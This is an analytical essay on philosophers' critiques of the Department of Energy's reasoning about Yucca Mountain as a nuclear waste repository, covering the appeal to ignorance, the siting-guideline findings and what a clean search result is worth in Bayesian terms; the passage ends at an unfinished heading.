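# Philosophical Critiques of Inductive Reasoning in the Yucca Mountain Site Studies

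## The Yucca Mountain site study and the philosophers who criticized it

Yucca Mountain is a ridge of hardened volcanic ash in the desert northwest of Las Vegas, Nevada. In 1987 Congress made it the only site the US Department of Energy (DOE) could study for a permanent underground repository for the country's most radioactive waste. DOE then spent years and billions of dollars studying whether the site would contain that waste for at least 10,000 years. Nobody can run a test that long, and the geologist Macfarlane (2003), in *Underlying Yucca Mountain*, thought it highly likely that people will never know whether the repository worked.

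DOE therefore had to infer every answer from boreholes, short experiments, computer models and expert opinion. In the early 1990s a few philosophers of science, above all Kristin Shrader-Frechette, examined these inferences and argued that several did not support DOE's conclusions.

### How a repository works

Reactor operators replace uranium fuel once it can no longer produce power economically. The spent fuel is hot and intensely radioactive, so it sits in a pool of water until it has cooled enough to be moved into a dry cask. In the strict sense, high-level waste is the residue of reprocessing, in which a plant treats spent fuel chemically to recover plutonium and uranium. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Guidelines for the Preliminary Screening of Potential Sites* (1984) uses this definition and adds any other highly radioactive material that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission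 (NRC) decides needs permanent isolation. In ordinary use the phrase also covers spent fuel, which would have made up most of what went into Yucca Mountain.

Some ingredients of the waste decay very slowly. Plutonium has a half-life of 24,000 years, so half of any quantity decays in that time. After ten half-lives (240,000 years), about a thousandth remains. Shrader-Frechette (1993), in *Burying Uncertainty*, gives half-lives of 200,000 years for technetium-99 and 16 million years for iodine-129.

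The federal guidelines define isolation as inhibiting the transport of radioactive material enough to keep releases within set limits, so a repository is meant to delay the material's escape, not to hold all of it forever. Most of that transport is by water. Before buried waste can reach a person, water has to seep down to the tunnels, corrode a metal container, dissolve what is inside, and carry it through rock to an aquifer and on to a well or spring.

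Engineers and geologists count on each step to delay the waste's escape. NRC rules at the time required the waste packages to contain substantially all the waste for between 300 and 1,000 years, with the NRC setting the exact period. After that, no more than about one part in 100,000 of a given radionuclide (a radioactive kind of atom) could leave the engineered barriers each year. The rock had to provide delay too, with groundwater taking at least 1,000 years to travel from the repository's surroundings to the accessible environment.

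Yucca Mountain attracted geologists because it is dry. The planned tunnels lay about 300 meters below the surface but above the water table, in the unsaturated zone. The mountain gets about 15 centimeters of precipitation a year, and evaporation and plants remove about 95 percent of it. Macfarlane recounts that early estimates of the water seeping down to repository depth ranged from less than 0.5 to 4 millimeters a year. Geologists also expected help from zeolites, minerals in the volcanic rock that can bind cesium and strontium carried by water.

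How long would the water take? The guidelines define travel time by a formula that fits on one line:

*T* = *L* × *n* / *q*

Here *L* is the length of the path, *q* is the flux (the volume of water crossing a unit of area per year), and *n* is the effective porosity (the share of the rock that consists of connected openings through which water can move). Suppose, for illustration only, that the path is 300 meters long and the flux is 1 millimeter a year. If the water moves through pores that fill a tenth of the rock, the trip takes 30,000 years. If it runs down cracks that fill a thousandth of the rock, the trip takes 300 years. The desert is equally dry in both cases, but the water takes a different route. A borehole reveals only the rock it passes through.

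The site had undisputed drawbacks. Macfarlane compares it with criteria that the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 2003. These favor rock that has been stable for millions of years and groundwater with little free oxygen, since many metals and radionuclides are more stable in such water. Yucca Mountain lies in a region of earthquakes and fairly young volcanoes, and conditions in its rock are oxidizing.

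### From the 1982 act to 2026

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 committed the federal government to burying spent fuel and high-level waste in a mined repository. DOE would find and run the sites, the Environmental Protection Agency would write the radiation standards, and the NRC would issue the licenses. By 1986 DOE had cut a list of nine sites to three, in Washington State, Texas and Nevada, none of which was enthusiastic about hosting the repository. The act required DOE to study all three sites at once.

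In 1987 Congress amended the act and left Yucca Mountain as the only candidate site. DOE has always given technical reasons for the choice, such as the aridity and the long underground flow paths. Macfarlane adds that one study cost less than three, the government already owned the land, and Nevada had few people and two junior senators. Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts, an opponent of the site, complained that Congress had then told the agencies to find out "whether our political decision was scientifically supportable." The amendment raised the stakes of every later study, because DOE had no other site to turn to if it found Yucca Mountain unsuitable.

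The study at the center of the philosophical dispute is *Report of Early Site Suitability Evaluation of the Potential Repository Site*, usually called ESSE, which Younker, Andrews and colleagues published in January 1992. They compared what geologists then knew about the mountain with DOE's siting guidelines. The 17 authors worked for DOE's contractor Science Applications International Corporation, three national laboratories, the US Geological Survey and two consulting firms. They wrote in the abstract that their main purpose was to establish early on whether any feature of the site made it unsuitable, and they judged that nothing known so far did.

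The Department of Energy (DOE) changed its criteria for judging Yucca Mountain a few months before it recommended the site in 2002. In *Use of the 10 CFR Part 960 Siting Guidelines* (1995), DOE had announced that it would judge the site by the guidelines as they then stood. Its *General Guidelines for the Recommendation of Sites for Nuclear Waste Repositories* (2001) introduced separate criteria and a separate method for Yucca Mountain. Nevada objected to the recommendation, but Congress overrode the objection.

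DOE had planned to apply to the NRC for a license by 2004 but did not apply until June 2008. The Obama administration took office the next year, tried to withdraw the application and appointed a commission to recommend another approach. Funding ended soon afterward. The first Trump administration asked for funds to revive the program in fiscal years 2018 to 2020, and Congress refused. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), nobody has requested or provided funds since.

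At the end of 2026, Yucca Mountain is still the only repository site named in law, and work there stopped long ago. In *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States*, Larson (2026) counts 80 places around the country where waste is stored. By September 2025, the government had paid reactor owners $12.2 billion in settlements and judgments because it had not taken their fuel as agreed.

Northey and Camacho (2026) reported in July, in *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan*, that the second Trump administration wants to put waste in states willing to take it. The Department of Energy has signed memoranda with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho for nuclear "campuses" that could include waste disposal. Nevada's senators have proposed permanently ruling out Yucca Mountain, according to Portuondo (2026) in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*. Under a rule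 that the Department of Energy (2026) issued in May, effective July 13, the siting guidelines lapse after one year unless the agency extends them.

### The siting guidelines

The guidelines were in force in 1992, and much of the dispute over the ESSE concerns their wording. DOE had issued them in 1984 as Part 960 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 960). Eight technical guidelines apply to the period after the repository closes and cover matters such as groundwater, climate change, erosion and earthquakes. Eleven more apply to construction and operation.

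Each guideline has a *qualifying condition*, which a site must satisfy. Some also have a *disqualifying condition*, which eliminates a site. For instance, the groundwater guideline rules out a site if water from it would probably reach the accessible environment in less than 1,000 years along a likely and significant path. DOE must drop a site at any stage if the evidence supports a finding that a disqualifying condition exists or that the site cannot meet a qualifying one.

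The guidelines also grade the findings. An appendix, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Application of the System and Technical Guidelines During the Siting Process*, numbers them from 1 to 4. DOE called the weaker ones lower-level findings and the stronger ones higher-level findings. In their favorable form they amount to this:

| | Lower-level finding | Higher-level finding |
|---|---|---|
| Disqualifying condition | The evidence does not support a finding that the condition rules out the site (1) | The evidence supports a finding that the condition does not rule out the site and is not likely to (2) |
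| Qualifying condition | The evidence does not support a finding that the site is unlikely to meet the condition (3) | The evidence supports a finding that the site meets the condition and is likely to go on meeting it (4) |

(The current appendix mentions finding 4 without defining it. The definition in the table comes from the original version, which applied in 1992.)

Every finding also has an unfavorable form. For finding 3, it is that the evidence *does* support a finding that the site is unlikely to meet the condition. This is the exact denial of the favorable form, so one of the two must always hold, and an evaluator with no evidence about the site would have to enter the favorable one. At the higher level, however, the evidence may show neither that a site meets a condition nor that it does not, and then the evaluator can enter neither form of finding 4.

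DOE had a sensible reason for setting so weak a standard for lower-level findings. It used them to choose which sites deserved detailed study, before anyone had dug exploratory shafts, and demanding positive proof at that stage would have eliminated every candidate. The guidelines also required evaluators to make a higher-level finding whenever the evidence was sufficient and, when they had to fill gaps with assumptions, to choose ones more likely to underrate a site than overrate it. A lower-level finding is a reasonable ground for continuing to study a site, but it may not be any ground for calling the site suitable.

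### The critics

Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher of science then at the University of South Florida, wrote the fullest criticism. *Burying Uncertainty* goes beyond the logic of one site study and argues that the United States should postpone permanent burial because the scientific uncertainties are so great and the ethical burdens on later generations so heavy. The country should instead store the waste for about a century in monitored facilities that allow retrieval, in communities that have negotiated the terms, while it continues to test deep sites.

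Shrader-Frechette acknowledges that her proposal for surface storage goes against the policy of most governments and most scientific opinion. The National Academy of Sciences had favored burial since the 1950s. The logical objections are also not enough to support the proposal. Even if DOE reasoned badly about Yucca Mountain, surface storage could still be the worse choice, because it depends on people guarding the waste competently for a century.

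The National Science Foundation supported research for Shrader-Frechette's book from 1984 to 1987, under a grant on ethical and value issues in siting radioactive waste facilities. In 1991, DOE and the state of Nevada provided a grant on expert judgment in assessing waste risks. DOE was studying the site and Nevada was fighting it in court, so both parties to the dispute had paid for some of the work. Shrader-Frechette states that the opinions are the author's own. Readers who suspect bias toward either party can check the arguments, which rely mostly on published DOE documents.

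The book's acknowledgments thank two other scholars in this circle for criticizing earlier drafts. Richard Watson, a philosopher at Washington University in St. Louis, was best known for his work on Descartes, but he also explored caves and wrote about explanation and prediction in geology. Naomi Oreskes trained and worked as a geologist before turning to the history of science, and later wrote with Shrader-Frechette about what scientists can establish with computer models of the earth.

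### Deduction, induction and judgments about method

The critics' case relies on the distinction, taught in introductory logic courses, between valid and invalid arguments. An argument is *deductively valid* if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. For example, every train from platform 4 stops in Boston, and this train leaves from platform 4, so this train stops in Boston. The premises may be false, but nobody can consistently accept both and reject the conclusion. Swapping the second premise and the conclusion makes the argument invalid, because a train that stops in Boston may leave from another platform.

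An argument is *inductively strong* if its premises, when true, make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. For example, if a car has started every morning this winter, it is reasonable to conclude that it will start tomorrow, although the battery may die overnight. Inductive strength comes in degrees, and new information can destroy it. If the driver left the headlights on this evening, the car's record is much weaker evidence that it will start.

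All predictions about a repository are inductive, so the word "invalid" is ambiguous in this debate. Shrader-Frechette argues that nobody can at present defend permanent burial without using invalid inferences. If "invalid" meant only "deductively invalid", this would be true but harmless to DOE, since the argument about the car is deductively invalid too. Elsewhere in the book, Shrader-Frechette is more careful, granting that much of science falls short at some time of the strict conditions for a deductive explanation, and not faulting risk studies for doing so. Shrader-Frechette objects that many of these studies fail to give even good inductive grounds for their conclusions. That charge would hurt DOE, but a critic has to establish it case by case, by showing how little the evidence raised the probability of the conclusion.

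The remaining term, *methodological value judgment*, is Shrader-Frechette's own. It means an interpretation of data, inferences or theories that depends on how the interpreter ranks scientific virtues such as predictive power, simplicity and consistency with other knowledge. These values are usually not moral ones. Suppose two people planning a drive on a mountain road look at the arrival time on a navigation app. One trusts it because it agrees with the map and the speed limits. The other ignores it because nobody has checked the app on that road. They have the same information but differ over what makes an estimate trustworthy. Scientists disagree in the same way over a groundwater model that fits the available data but that nobody has tested in the field.

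Such judgments can change a result greatly. Shrader-Frechette's best example comes from radiation medicine, where researchers had good data on high doses and had to choose a curve to extend them to low ones. For an exposure of 10 rads (an older unit of absorbed dose), one curve predicted 560 extra cancers per million people, excluding leukemia and multiple myeloma. A second predicted 4,732 and a third 10,630, about 19 times the lowest figure. According to Shrader-Frechette, a National Academy of Sciences committee saw no reason to prefer one curve over another at low doses.

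Judgments about method are not arbitrary, because evidence from similar cases or from short-term predictions can count for or against them. Shrader-Frechette accepts that all science involves such judgments, but objects that risk assessors often made them without noticing, made some of them badly, and then reported the results as purely technical findings.

*Burying Uncertainty* catalogs many faults of this kind in the Yucca Mountain studies, but its argument rests mainly on three. The first is the appeal to ignorance, which means judging the site suitable because nobody has shown that it is unsuitable. The second is extrapolation from thin data, which means using a few years of tests and a small number of rock samples to predict how a whole mountain will behave over 10,000 years. The third is the misuse of expert opinion, which means presenting a number for how strongly specialists believe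 something as though somebody had measured it.

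## Judging the site suitable because nothing had disqualified it

The appeal to ignorance that Shrader-Frechette finds in the ESSE comes from a voting rule. Sixteen of the 17 authors were voting members of the Core Team. For each condition in the siting guidelines, one member gathered the evidence and proposed a position, a few colleagues checked it, and the team debated it and voted. If every member judged that "current information does not indicate that the site is unsuitable," Younker and colleagues reported that the evidence supported at least a lower-level suitability finding. A higher-level finding also required every member to judge that new information was unlikely to change the conclusion, so a single dissent could keep the finding at the lower level. Members abstained on subjects they did not know, so a unanimous vote could involve fewer than 16 people.

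### From the rule to a belief about the mountain

For any one qualifying condition, a reader gets from this rule to a belief about Yucca Mountain in five steps:

1. If current information does not indicate that the site fails the condition, the evidence supports a lower-level suitability finding.
2. Current information does not indicate that the site fails the condition.
3. So the evidence supports a lower-level suitability finding.
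4. If the evidence supports a lower-level suitability finding, the site is likely to meet the condition.
5. So the site is likely to meet the condition.

If step 2 is true, the argument is sound through step 3. Step 1 is true by definition because Younker and colleagues describe a lower-level finding as the negation of an unsuitability finding.

Step 4 goes beyond the federal wording. The official favorable finding is that the evidence does not support calling the site "not likely to meet" the condition. In their table of definitions, Younker and colleagues changed this to a statement that the site *is* likely to meet the condition, although more information could change the conclusion. In their table of results, they wrote "is likely to be met" beside seven of the ten qualifying conditions for the period after closure.

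The two wordings mean very different things. If a patient has never had a blood test, a doctor can truthfully write that no test shows diabetes, but cannot conclude from this that the patient probably does not have it.

DOE's guidelines define an event as likely only if there is a reasonable basis for confidence that it will occur. Anyone who calls a condition likely to be met is therefore claiming that such a basis exists, whereas the double negative can be true even when nobody has one.

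The definition doesn't make clear what "not likely" means. It could mean that there is no reasonable basis for confidence that the site will meet the condition. In that case an evaluator who knew nothing would have to enter the unfavorable finding, and a favorable one would require evidence. Or it could mean that there is a reasonable basis for confidence that the site will *fail*, in which case a site passes until somebody has good reason to think it won't meet the condition. Younker and colleagues chose this stronger meaning when they interpreted the phrase in the natural resources guideline, and it is the only one that fits their voting rule.

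### Earthquakes, volcanoes and groundwater

The tectonics guideline covers earthquakes, fault movement and volcanoes. Its qualifying condition is that such events are not likely to cause releases above the legal limits. DOE first applied the guideline in a 1986 environmental assessment. Its assessors wrote that they had identified no mechanism by which the expected tectonic events could lead to unacceptable releases, and concluded that the evidence did not support a finding that the site was unlikely to qualify. Shrader-Frechette quotes this conclusion as an obvious appeal to ignorance.

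The assessors had done some work, although the passage looks as bad as she says when quoted alone. They had estimated that the largest earthquake near the site would have a magnitude of 6.8, on a fault about 14 kilometers to the west. They accepted that fault movement might break some waste containers. They calculated that releases would stay within the limits even if the containers lasted only 300 years and the flow of water through the rock was 40 times their highest estimate.

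By 1992 geologists also had a better estimate of the volcanic risk. They put the chance of a new volcanic center forming in the region at about 2.3 in a million per year, or 0.023 over 10,000 years. If one did form, the chance that it would break into the repository was about 0.0027. The product is about 0.00006, or 1 in 16,000, roughly half the 1986 figure. The inputs were open to dispute because some geologists dated the youngest nearby cone to about 130,000 years ago, while others saw signs of repeated eruptions, some within the past 45,000 years. But even if the estimated rates turn out to be wrong, an argument based on them is not an appeal to ignorance.

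The Core Team knew much less about other tectonic hazards. Younker and colleagues admitted that they could not meaningfully estimate the probability of fault movement or of different strengths of shaking, or the damage that either would do to the waste packages.

The water table under the mountain lies at least 250 meters below the planned tunnels, but two kilometers to the north it is higher than the tunnels would be. Nobody knew what held the water back. Most calculations suggested that an earthquake would raise the water table at the site by no more than a few meters. The geologist Szymanski had proposed in 1989 that tectonic forces could raise it much further, and two expert panels had yet to report on the idea. The Core Team asked for deeper drilling to investigate.

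Given these gaps, the team was right to support only a lower-level finding on this condition. The table of results nevertheless lists the condition as "likely to be met."

The guideline's *disqualifying* condition is narrower and eliminates a site only if the geological record makes it likely that fault movement or shaking will cause a loss of isolation. The team supported a higher-level finding on this condition. In the summary, they justify it thinly, by stating that they had identified no credible scenario in which such a loss would happen.

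The full chapter makes a better case, because the geologists had looked in places where they might well have found trouble. They had dug trenches across the main faults and found no sign of the large single displacements that accompany the most powerful earthquakes. Violent shaking might have overturned boulders on the steep slopes, but those with a thick mineral varnish had not turned over since the varnish formed. One question remained about the Ghost Dance Fault, which crosses the planned repository. The team knew of no evidence that it had moved in roughly the past two million years, but wanted further study.

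### Minerals and human intrusion

People could also release the waste by accident if they drilled into the repository looking for gold, oil or water. The natural resources guideline requires that resources at or near the site not be likely to attract activities that would cause excessive releases. It does not cover people who dig up the waste on purpose. In 1986 DOE's assessors argued that the site had no known valuable resources, and that the evidence therefore did not support a finding that the site was unlikely to qualify.

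The word "known" makes it hard to tell from the sentence whether anybody had looked. Younker and colleagues describe a 1989 survey of adjoining land, for which geologists analyzed more than 200 samples. The richest contained 0.023 parts per million of gold, and the few samples with unusual amounts of metal came from more than four kilometers outside the main repository area. The survey is evidence that there is no gold near the surface, but it is much weaker evidence about deeper rock, since it gave no detailed basis for judging anything more than several hundred meters down.

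The team also reported having few chemical measurements from boreholes and none from soils, and it wanted a fuller assessment of oil and gas. Companies had meanwhile found new gold deposits in the surrounding region, where one mine had already produced several hundred thousand ounces. The team again stopped at a lower-level finding.

The largest gap is in the guideline's "reasonable projections" of value, scarcity and technology, which more drilling would not improve. Nobody in 1900, for example, would have thought of prospecting for uranium to run power stations. Younker and colleagues explain that in economic geology "the foreseeable future" usually means anything from the next few years to a decade, and occasionally 30 years. They add that DOE might not close the repository for 150 years, and that nobody should treat a resource estimate as credible for that long. Even a 30-year forecast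 covers only 0.3 percent of the 10,000 years.

DOE planned to mark the site with monuments that would warn people away. The team was confident that this could work, partly because boulder deposits on the mountain had stayed in place for at least 170,000 years. This shows that a stone marker might survive, but not that anyone who found it would understand or obey the warning. The Environmental Protection Agency would not let DOE count on active human control of the site for more than a century.

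Shrader-Frechette's strongest argument concerns human intrusion. The ESSE acknowledged that the analyses of repository performance had not quantified disruptive events such as faulting or human intrusion. It said instead that studies of these events had found nothing to indicate that the site was likely to be disqualified. Yet in 1990 the consulting firm Golder Associates had found that the repository might break the federal standards only if a disruptive event released waste directly. For intrusion, then, the ESSE relied on the lack of disqualifying findings in studies that had not measured the danger.

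### "Not yet known"

Shrader-Frechette writes that "nothing follows" from ignorance, but she sensibly allows that people are only ever partly ignorant and that a thorough search that finds nothing can justify a conclusion. She objects that DOE's searches were less thorough and less representative than they could have been.

She also applies the label too broadly, to cover other mistakes. For example, DOE's scientists estimated the failure rate of waste canisters before anyone had settled on a design, and she calls this an appeal to ignorance, although in some tests every canister made of the reference material had cracked within a year. If so, the scientists discounted evidence they had, which is a different error and may be a worse one.

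Her main explanation is that DOE forced its evaluators to use a "two-valued" logic, in which a site is either suitable or unsuitable. She argues that scientists use a three-valued logic, in which tests may refute a hypothesis, confirm it, or leave it uncertain, and that a hypothesis that has merely survived testing so far is still uncertain.

Some of her supporting arguments are weak. She says that scientists can confirm a hypothesis only after running every relevant test on every relevant case, but by that standard nobody has confirmed that copper conducts electricity. She also appeals to Bayesian decision theory, which she says has a category for "uncertain" decisions. That category applies when a decision-maker cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes. It is not a third verdict on a hypothesis, and most Bayesians would assign a probability anyway.

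In another of her examples, engineers had long thought that they could lock liquid waste safely inside glass. But in 1992, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory dripped water onto a small cylinder of radioactive glass at one drop a week, and the glass slowly changed into a form that shed tiny radioactive flakes, which water could carry away. The example is a good warning against overconfidence, but it does not show that evaluators need a third verdict, because the definition of a lower-level finding already includes the warning that new information could reverse it.

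The argument is better in a later article. Shrader-Frechette (1994), in *Science, environmental risk assessment, and the frame problem*, allows that scientists often have good reason to give a yes-or-no answer. If ecologists search the 554 acres of Muir Woods in California for black bears, using reliable methods, and find none, they can reasonably accept that no bears live there. Scientists may also accept a hypothesis provisionally because it is better than any rival, or because it is a hypothesis of no effect and nobody has shown an effect.

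She argues that none of these reasons applies to Yucca Mountain. Nobody can rigorously test a prediction about the next 10,000 years. Congress had ended the comparison with other sites. And if people assume a hazard is harmless until somebody proves otherwise, the public suffers if they are wrong, which raises the question of who should carry the burden of proof.

Was the scheme really two-valued? The Core Team had three possible outcomes for each condition, because a suitability finding could be lower-level or higher-level. An evaluator who did not know whether the site would pass had somewhere to put that answer. The trouble was that evaluators who thought the site would probably pass had to put theirs in the same place:

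| What the evaluators know about a qualifying condition | Finding | Wording in the 1992 results |
|---|---|---|
| They have good reason to think that the site will fail | Unsuitable | (Not used for any condition) |
| They know almost nothing | Lower-level suitability | Likely to be met |
| They have fair but incomplete evidence that the site will pass | Lower-level suitability | Likely to be met |
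| They have strong evidence, and more is unlikely to change their minds | Higher-level suitability | Met |

The charge of two-valued logic is not quite right, but it points to a real defect, the lack of a separate verdict of "not yet known." That verdict would have divided the two middle rows and shown readers which of the seven lower-level findings rested on evidence.

### Other charges of bad logic

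Shrader-Frechette also accuses the evaluators of *affirming the consequent*, which means reasoning from "if P, then Q" and "Q" to "P." For example, the lawn will be wet if it rained overnight, but a wet lawn doesn't prove that it rained, because somebody may have left a sprinkler on. On her account, the evaluators made the same mistake when they assumed that a suitable site would have nothing to disqualify it, found nothing, and concluded that the site was suitable.

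This inference is deductively invalid, but scientists reason in much the same way whenever they gain confidence in a theory because its predictions come true. A wet lawn is evidence of rain, especially if the neighbors seldom run their sprinklers. The criticism is therefore weak until somebody estimates how often evaluators would find nothing wrong with an unsuitable site.

*Begging the question* means assuming what one is trying to prove. John Bell, a health physicist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, was an outside reviewer of the evaluation. The authors had written that the repository would not release a significant amount of radioactive material, and Bell asked how they had decided what was significant. They replied that the answer would come from a dose model and calculations they had yet to complete.

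The answer is embarrassing but not circular. Younker and colleagues also based their confidence on long experience of controlling releases at power plants and reprocessing plants, and they supported only a lower-level finding on radiological safety because site-specific calculations were missing. Shrader-Frechette applies the term to anyone who has some evidence and overstates it, which most logicians would call a hasty conclusion.

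She comes closer with the dispute over whether a wetter climate could flood the repository. She says the authors reported the experts' disagreement and sided with those who expected no flooding, without explaining why their arguments were better. They did not explain, for instance, the fossils of several wet-climate species found near the mountain. The authors may well have been right, since a National Academy of Sciences panel had reached the same conclusion, but they had not shown it.

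The last charge concerns how the Core Team interpreted the natural resources guideline. The team considered only resources that are valuable now when deciding whether the site was disqualified, but it also considered resources that might become valuable in the foreseeable future when deciding whether the site qualified. Shrader-Frechette concludes that this made the site easier to qualify than to disqualify, because future events could count for it but not against it.

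This gets the guidelines backward. Including future resources makes a qualifying condition harder to meet, since the site then has to be unattractive to future prospectors as well as today's. DOE must drop a site that cannot meet a qualifying condition, so future resources can eliminate a site.

The mistake may come from a confusing sentence in which Younker and colleagues define a suitability finding as the absence of a disqualifying condition "or" the presence of a qualifying one. They make clear on the same page that each kind of condition has its own kind of finding.

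A smaller complaint remains. The guideline itself mentions "likely future activities" to recover minerals that are valuable today. The team interpreted this to cover only the near future, then decided that the disqualifying conditions needed no further work.

### The peer reviewers

Most of the Core Team's members worked for organizations that were already studying the site. According to Shrader-Frechette, Nevada officials and members of Congress argued that assessors who wanted more of this work had a reason to be optimistic. That suspicion applied less to the 14 outside reviewers, eleven university scientists and three consultants who had had little to do with the repository program.

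Each reviewer concentrated on the guidelines in his own field, and some of the comments changed the evaluation. Marco Einaudi, an economic geologist at Stanford, pointed out that companies had recently found gold in districts known for copper and other base metals. Younker and colleagues added the examples and conceded that only a careful evaluation could determine the site's mineral potential.

Reviewers also objected that they could judge the site only suitable or unsuitable. Shrader-Frechette names Einaudi, the hydrologist David Kreamer and the earthquake specialist Walter Arabasz among them. She quotes a comment that there was not enough defensible information about the site "to warrant acceptance or rejection." In a joint statement, all 14 reviewers warned that standard statistics could not express the large uncertainties about future geological activity and resources.

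Yet most of them signed a form stating that the conclusions about the status of the lower-level and higher-level findings were "balanced and defensible," and that the revised evaluation dealt adequately with their comments. Signing seems inconsistent with thinking that nobody knew enough to accept or reject the site. Shrader-Frechette explains it by arguing that DOE had not allowed them to say anything else. As evidence, she cites a statement that the guidelines "do not allow a 'no decision' finding" and that the Core Team had therefore followed the guidelines' intent.

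Shrader-Frechette's two accounts differ on who wrote this sentence. In the book, she attributes it to the Core Team but adds in brackets that this was a team "of peer reviewers." In the article, she attributes it to the peer reviewers. The two groups had no members in common. Authorship matters because the reviewers would have been reporting a restriction on their own judgment, whereas the Core Team would have been defending its own work against a critic.

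The sentence almost certainly came from the Core Team. It defends the team's conduct and reads like a response to the complaint about missing information. The article cites both to the same page of the U.S. Department of Energy's *Report of the Peer Review Panel on the early site suitability evaluation*, which contains the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses.

This response is only partly convincing. The guidelines do allow only two choices at the lower level, but they applied to DOE's formal findings, and the Core Team was not making any. It was advising DOE on which findings the evidence could support, and it could have added a column to its table to show where it knew too little to judge.

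The reviewers' two positions are more compatible than Shrader-Frechette suggests. A reviewer can believe both that the evidence justifies neither accepting nor rejecting a site and that "lower-level" is the correct label for a condition in that state. In signing, the reviewers endorsed the labels without saying that the mountain was suitable for a repository.

### What the findings permitted

Younker and colleagues open their summary by judging the site suitable for "site characterization," or detailed study, and add that DOE needed more information before it could make a final recommendation about building a repository. They also note that these were the team's judgments, not DOE's. Shrader-Frechette leaves out this qualification when she writes in the article that the ESSE reported the site to be suitable.

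If a lower-level finding only permits more study, it does little harm to give the same finding to a well-understood site and a barely known one. An evaluator who wrote "not yet known" would probably also recommend more study. The rule is reasonable for deciding whether to keep studying a site, and its double-negative wording does not overstate the evidence.

The wording in the tables is harder to defend because it could obscure substantial uncertainty. For example, the groundwater guideline's disqualifying condition set a limit of 1,000 years. The authors wrote that the evidence did not exclude a small number of fast paths that could break this limit, but the table described the condition as "not likely to be present."

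The other example is carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that can escape from the waste as carbon dioxide gas and rise through dry rock. In the chapter on tectonics, the authors mention that carbon-14 releases had a significant probability of exceeding the legal limit, even without an earthquake or a volcano. But the table lists the overall condition for the period after closure, that the repository meet the legal standards, as "likely to be met." The authors discussed the problem in their summary, where they expected the radiation doses to be negligible and suspected that the limit was stricter than the hazard justified. Even so, the condition required the repository to meet the limit. A "significant" probability of failure may be well below one half, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other, but a reader who saw only the table would not learn about the problem.

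A suitable site has to meet every condition, so each "likely" entry can be correct even if the site has only about an even chance of being suitable. Suppose, for illustration, that six conditions are independent and the site has a 90 percent chance of meeting each. Its chance of meeting all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. This is not an estimate for Yucca Mountain, because the real conditions overlap and the team also assessed the system as a whole.

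The fallacy therefore occurs at step 4, when someone takes a lower-level finding as a reason to think the site will probably contain the waste. Shrader-Frechette is wrong to attribute it to the rule itself, but she did not invent the misreading. Calling the result a "suitability finding" and replacing the double negative with "likely" encouraged it.

Her criticism might have been stronger if she had concentrated on the higher-level findings, which make positive claims and which DOE could act on by ending its investigation. Younker and colleagues recommended formally closing issues when more testing was unlikely to change the conclusion, although they noted that DOE might continue some tests for other reasons. For erosion, the dissolving of rock, and fault movement as a disqualifying condition, the reason they gave in their summary was that they had identified no credible scenario for failure.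 The strength of that reason depends on how likely they were to identify such a scenario if one existed.

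## When failing to find a hazard is evidence that there is none

A guard who walks through a lit warehouse and sees nobody has good reason to think it is empty, but a guard who sees nobody through the keyhole has almost no reason to think so. Their searches differ in *detection probability*, the chance that a search would have found a hazard if the hazard existed. This probability also determines how much DOE's evaluators learned when they looked for hazards at Yucca Mountain and found none.

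### What a clean result is worth

Let *p* be the probability, before anyone searches, that a site has some hazard, and let *d* be the detection probability. Assume that the search never gives a false alarm. It can then find nothing for either of two reasons. The site may have the hazard and the search may miss it, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *d*). Or the site may have no hazard, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in. By that rule, the probability that the hazard is there anyway is the chance of a miss divided by the total chance of finding nothing:

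*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

If 100 of 1,000 sites have the hazard, *p* is 10 percent. A search with a detection probability of 30 percent finds the hazard at 30 of those 100 sites and misses it at 70. It also finds nothing at the 900 safe sites, so 970 sites have clean results, and 70 of them, or 7.2 percent, are hazardous. With a detection probability of 95 percent, the search misses only 5 hazardous sites, and the hazardous share of sites with clean results falls to 5 in 905, or 0.55 percent.

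Finding nothing makes the hazard less likely, unless the search could not have found it, in which case the probability stays the same. Shrader-Frechette's claim that nothing follows from ignorance is strictly true only of searches of that kind. It is nearly true of the search with a 30 percent chance of finding the hazard, though, since few people would change a decision because a risk fell from 10 percent to 7.2 percent.

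A clean result is weaker evidence of safety when the search can raise false alarms. Suppose the 30 percent search also raises an alarm at one in five safe sites. A clean result then lowers the probability of a hazard only to 8.9 percent, because fewer safe sites produce clean results.

People who disagree about *p* can still agree about *d*. If a search produces no false alarms, a clean result multiplies the odds of a hazard by 1 − *d*, whatever the odds were before. After a 95 percent search finds nothing, a 10 percent probability of a hazard falls to 0.55 percent, and a 50 percent probability falls to 4.8 percent. For a unique mountain, *p* is largely a matter of opinion, so evaluators would do better to report how good the search was and let readers supply their own *p*. The Core Team's votes mixed the two, since members could support a finding either because the search had been thorough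 or because they had never expected a hazard.

### When nobody has measured the detection probability

Usually nobody knows *d*, the probability that a search will detect a hazard that exists. For a single search, we can use the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely each seems. If a method is equally likely to be excellent (95 percent) or useless (0 percent), the average is 47.5 percent, and finding nothing leaves a hazard ten times as likely as it would be if we knew the method was excellent.

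Repeating the search hardly helps. If the method is useless, its thousandth clean result is as worthless as its first. Several different methods are worth much more, provided that they miss things for unrelated reasons. In each case below, the hazard starts at 10 percent:

| Searches that found nothing | Probability of the hazard afterward |
|---|---|
| One search, 30 percent detection | 7.2 percent |
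| Ten such searches, all with the same blind spot | 7.2 percent |
| Ten such searches that miss for unrelated reasons | 0.31 percent |
| One search, 95 percent detection | 0.55 percent |
| One search by a method that is equally likely to be excellent or useless | 5.5 percent |
| Any number of searches by that method | Never below 5.3 percent |

Researchers can check whether a method detects what it should by testing it on a known case. A laboratory can try a blood test on patients who are known to have the disease, and geologists can run a survey over a deposit that a company is already mining. Nobody can test a repository study this way, because no repository is old enough to have failed after 5,000 years.

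Shrader-Frechette points out in her 1994 article that many studies of people exposed to hazardous substances are too insensitive to detect harm, because the samples are small and the diseases are rare. Statisticians call a study's detection probability its *power*, and a low-powered study that finds no harm is poor evidence of safety.

### Hazards nobody has thought of

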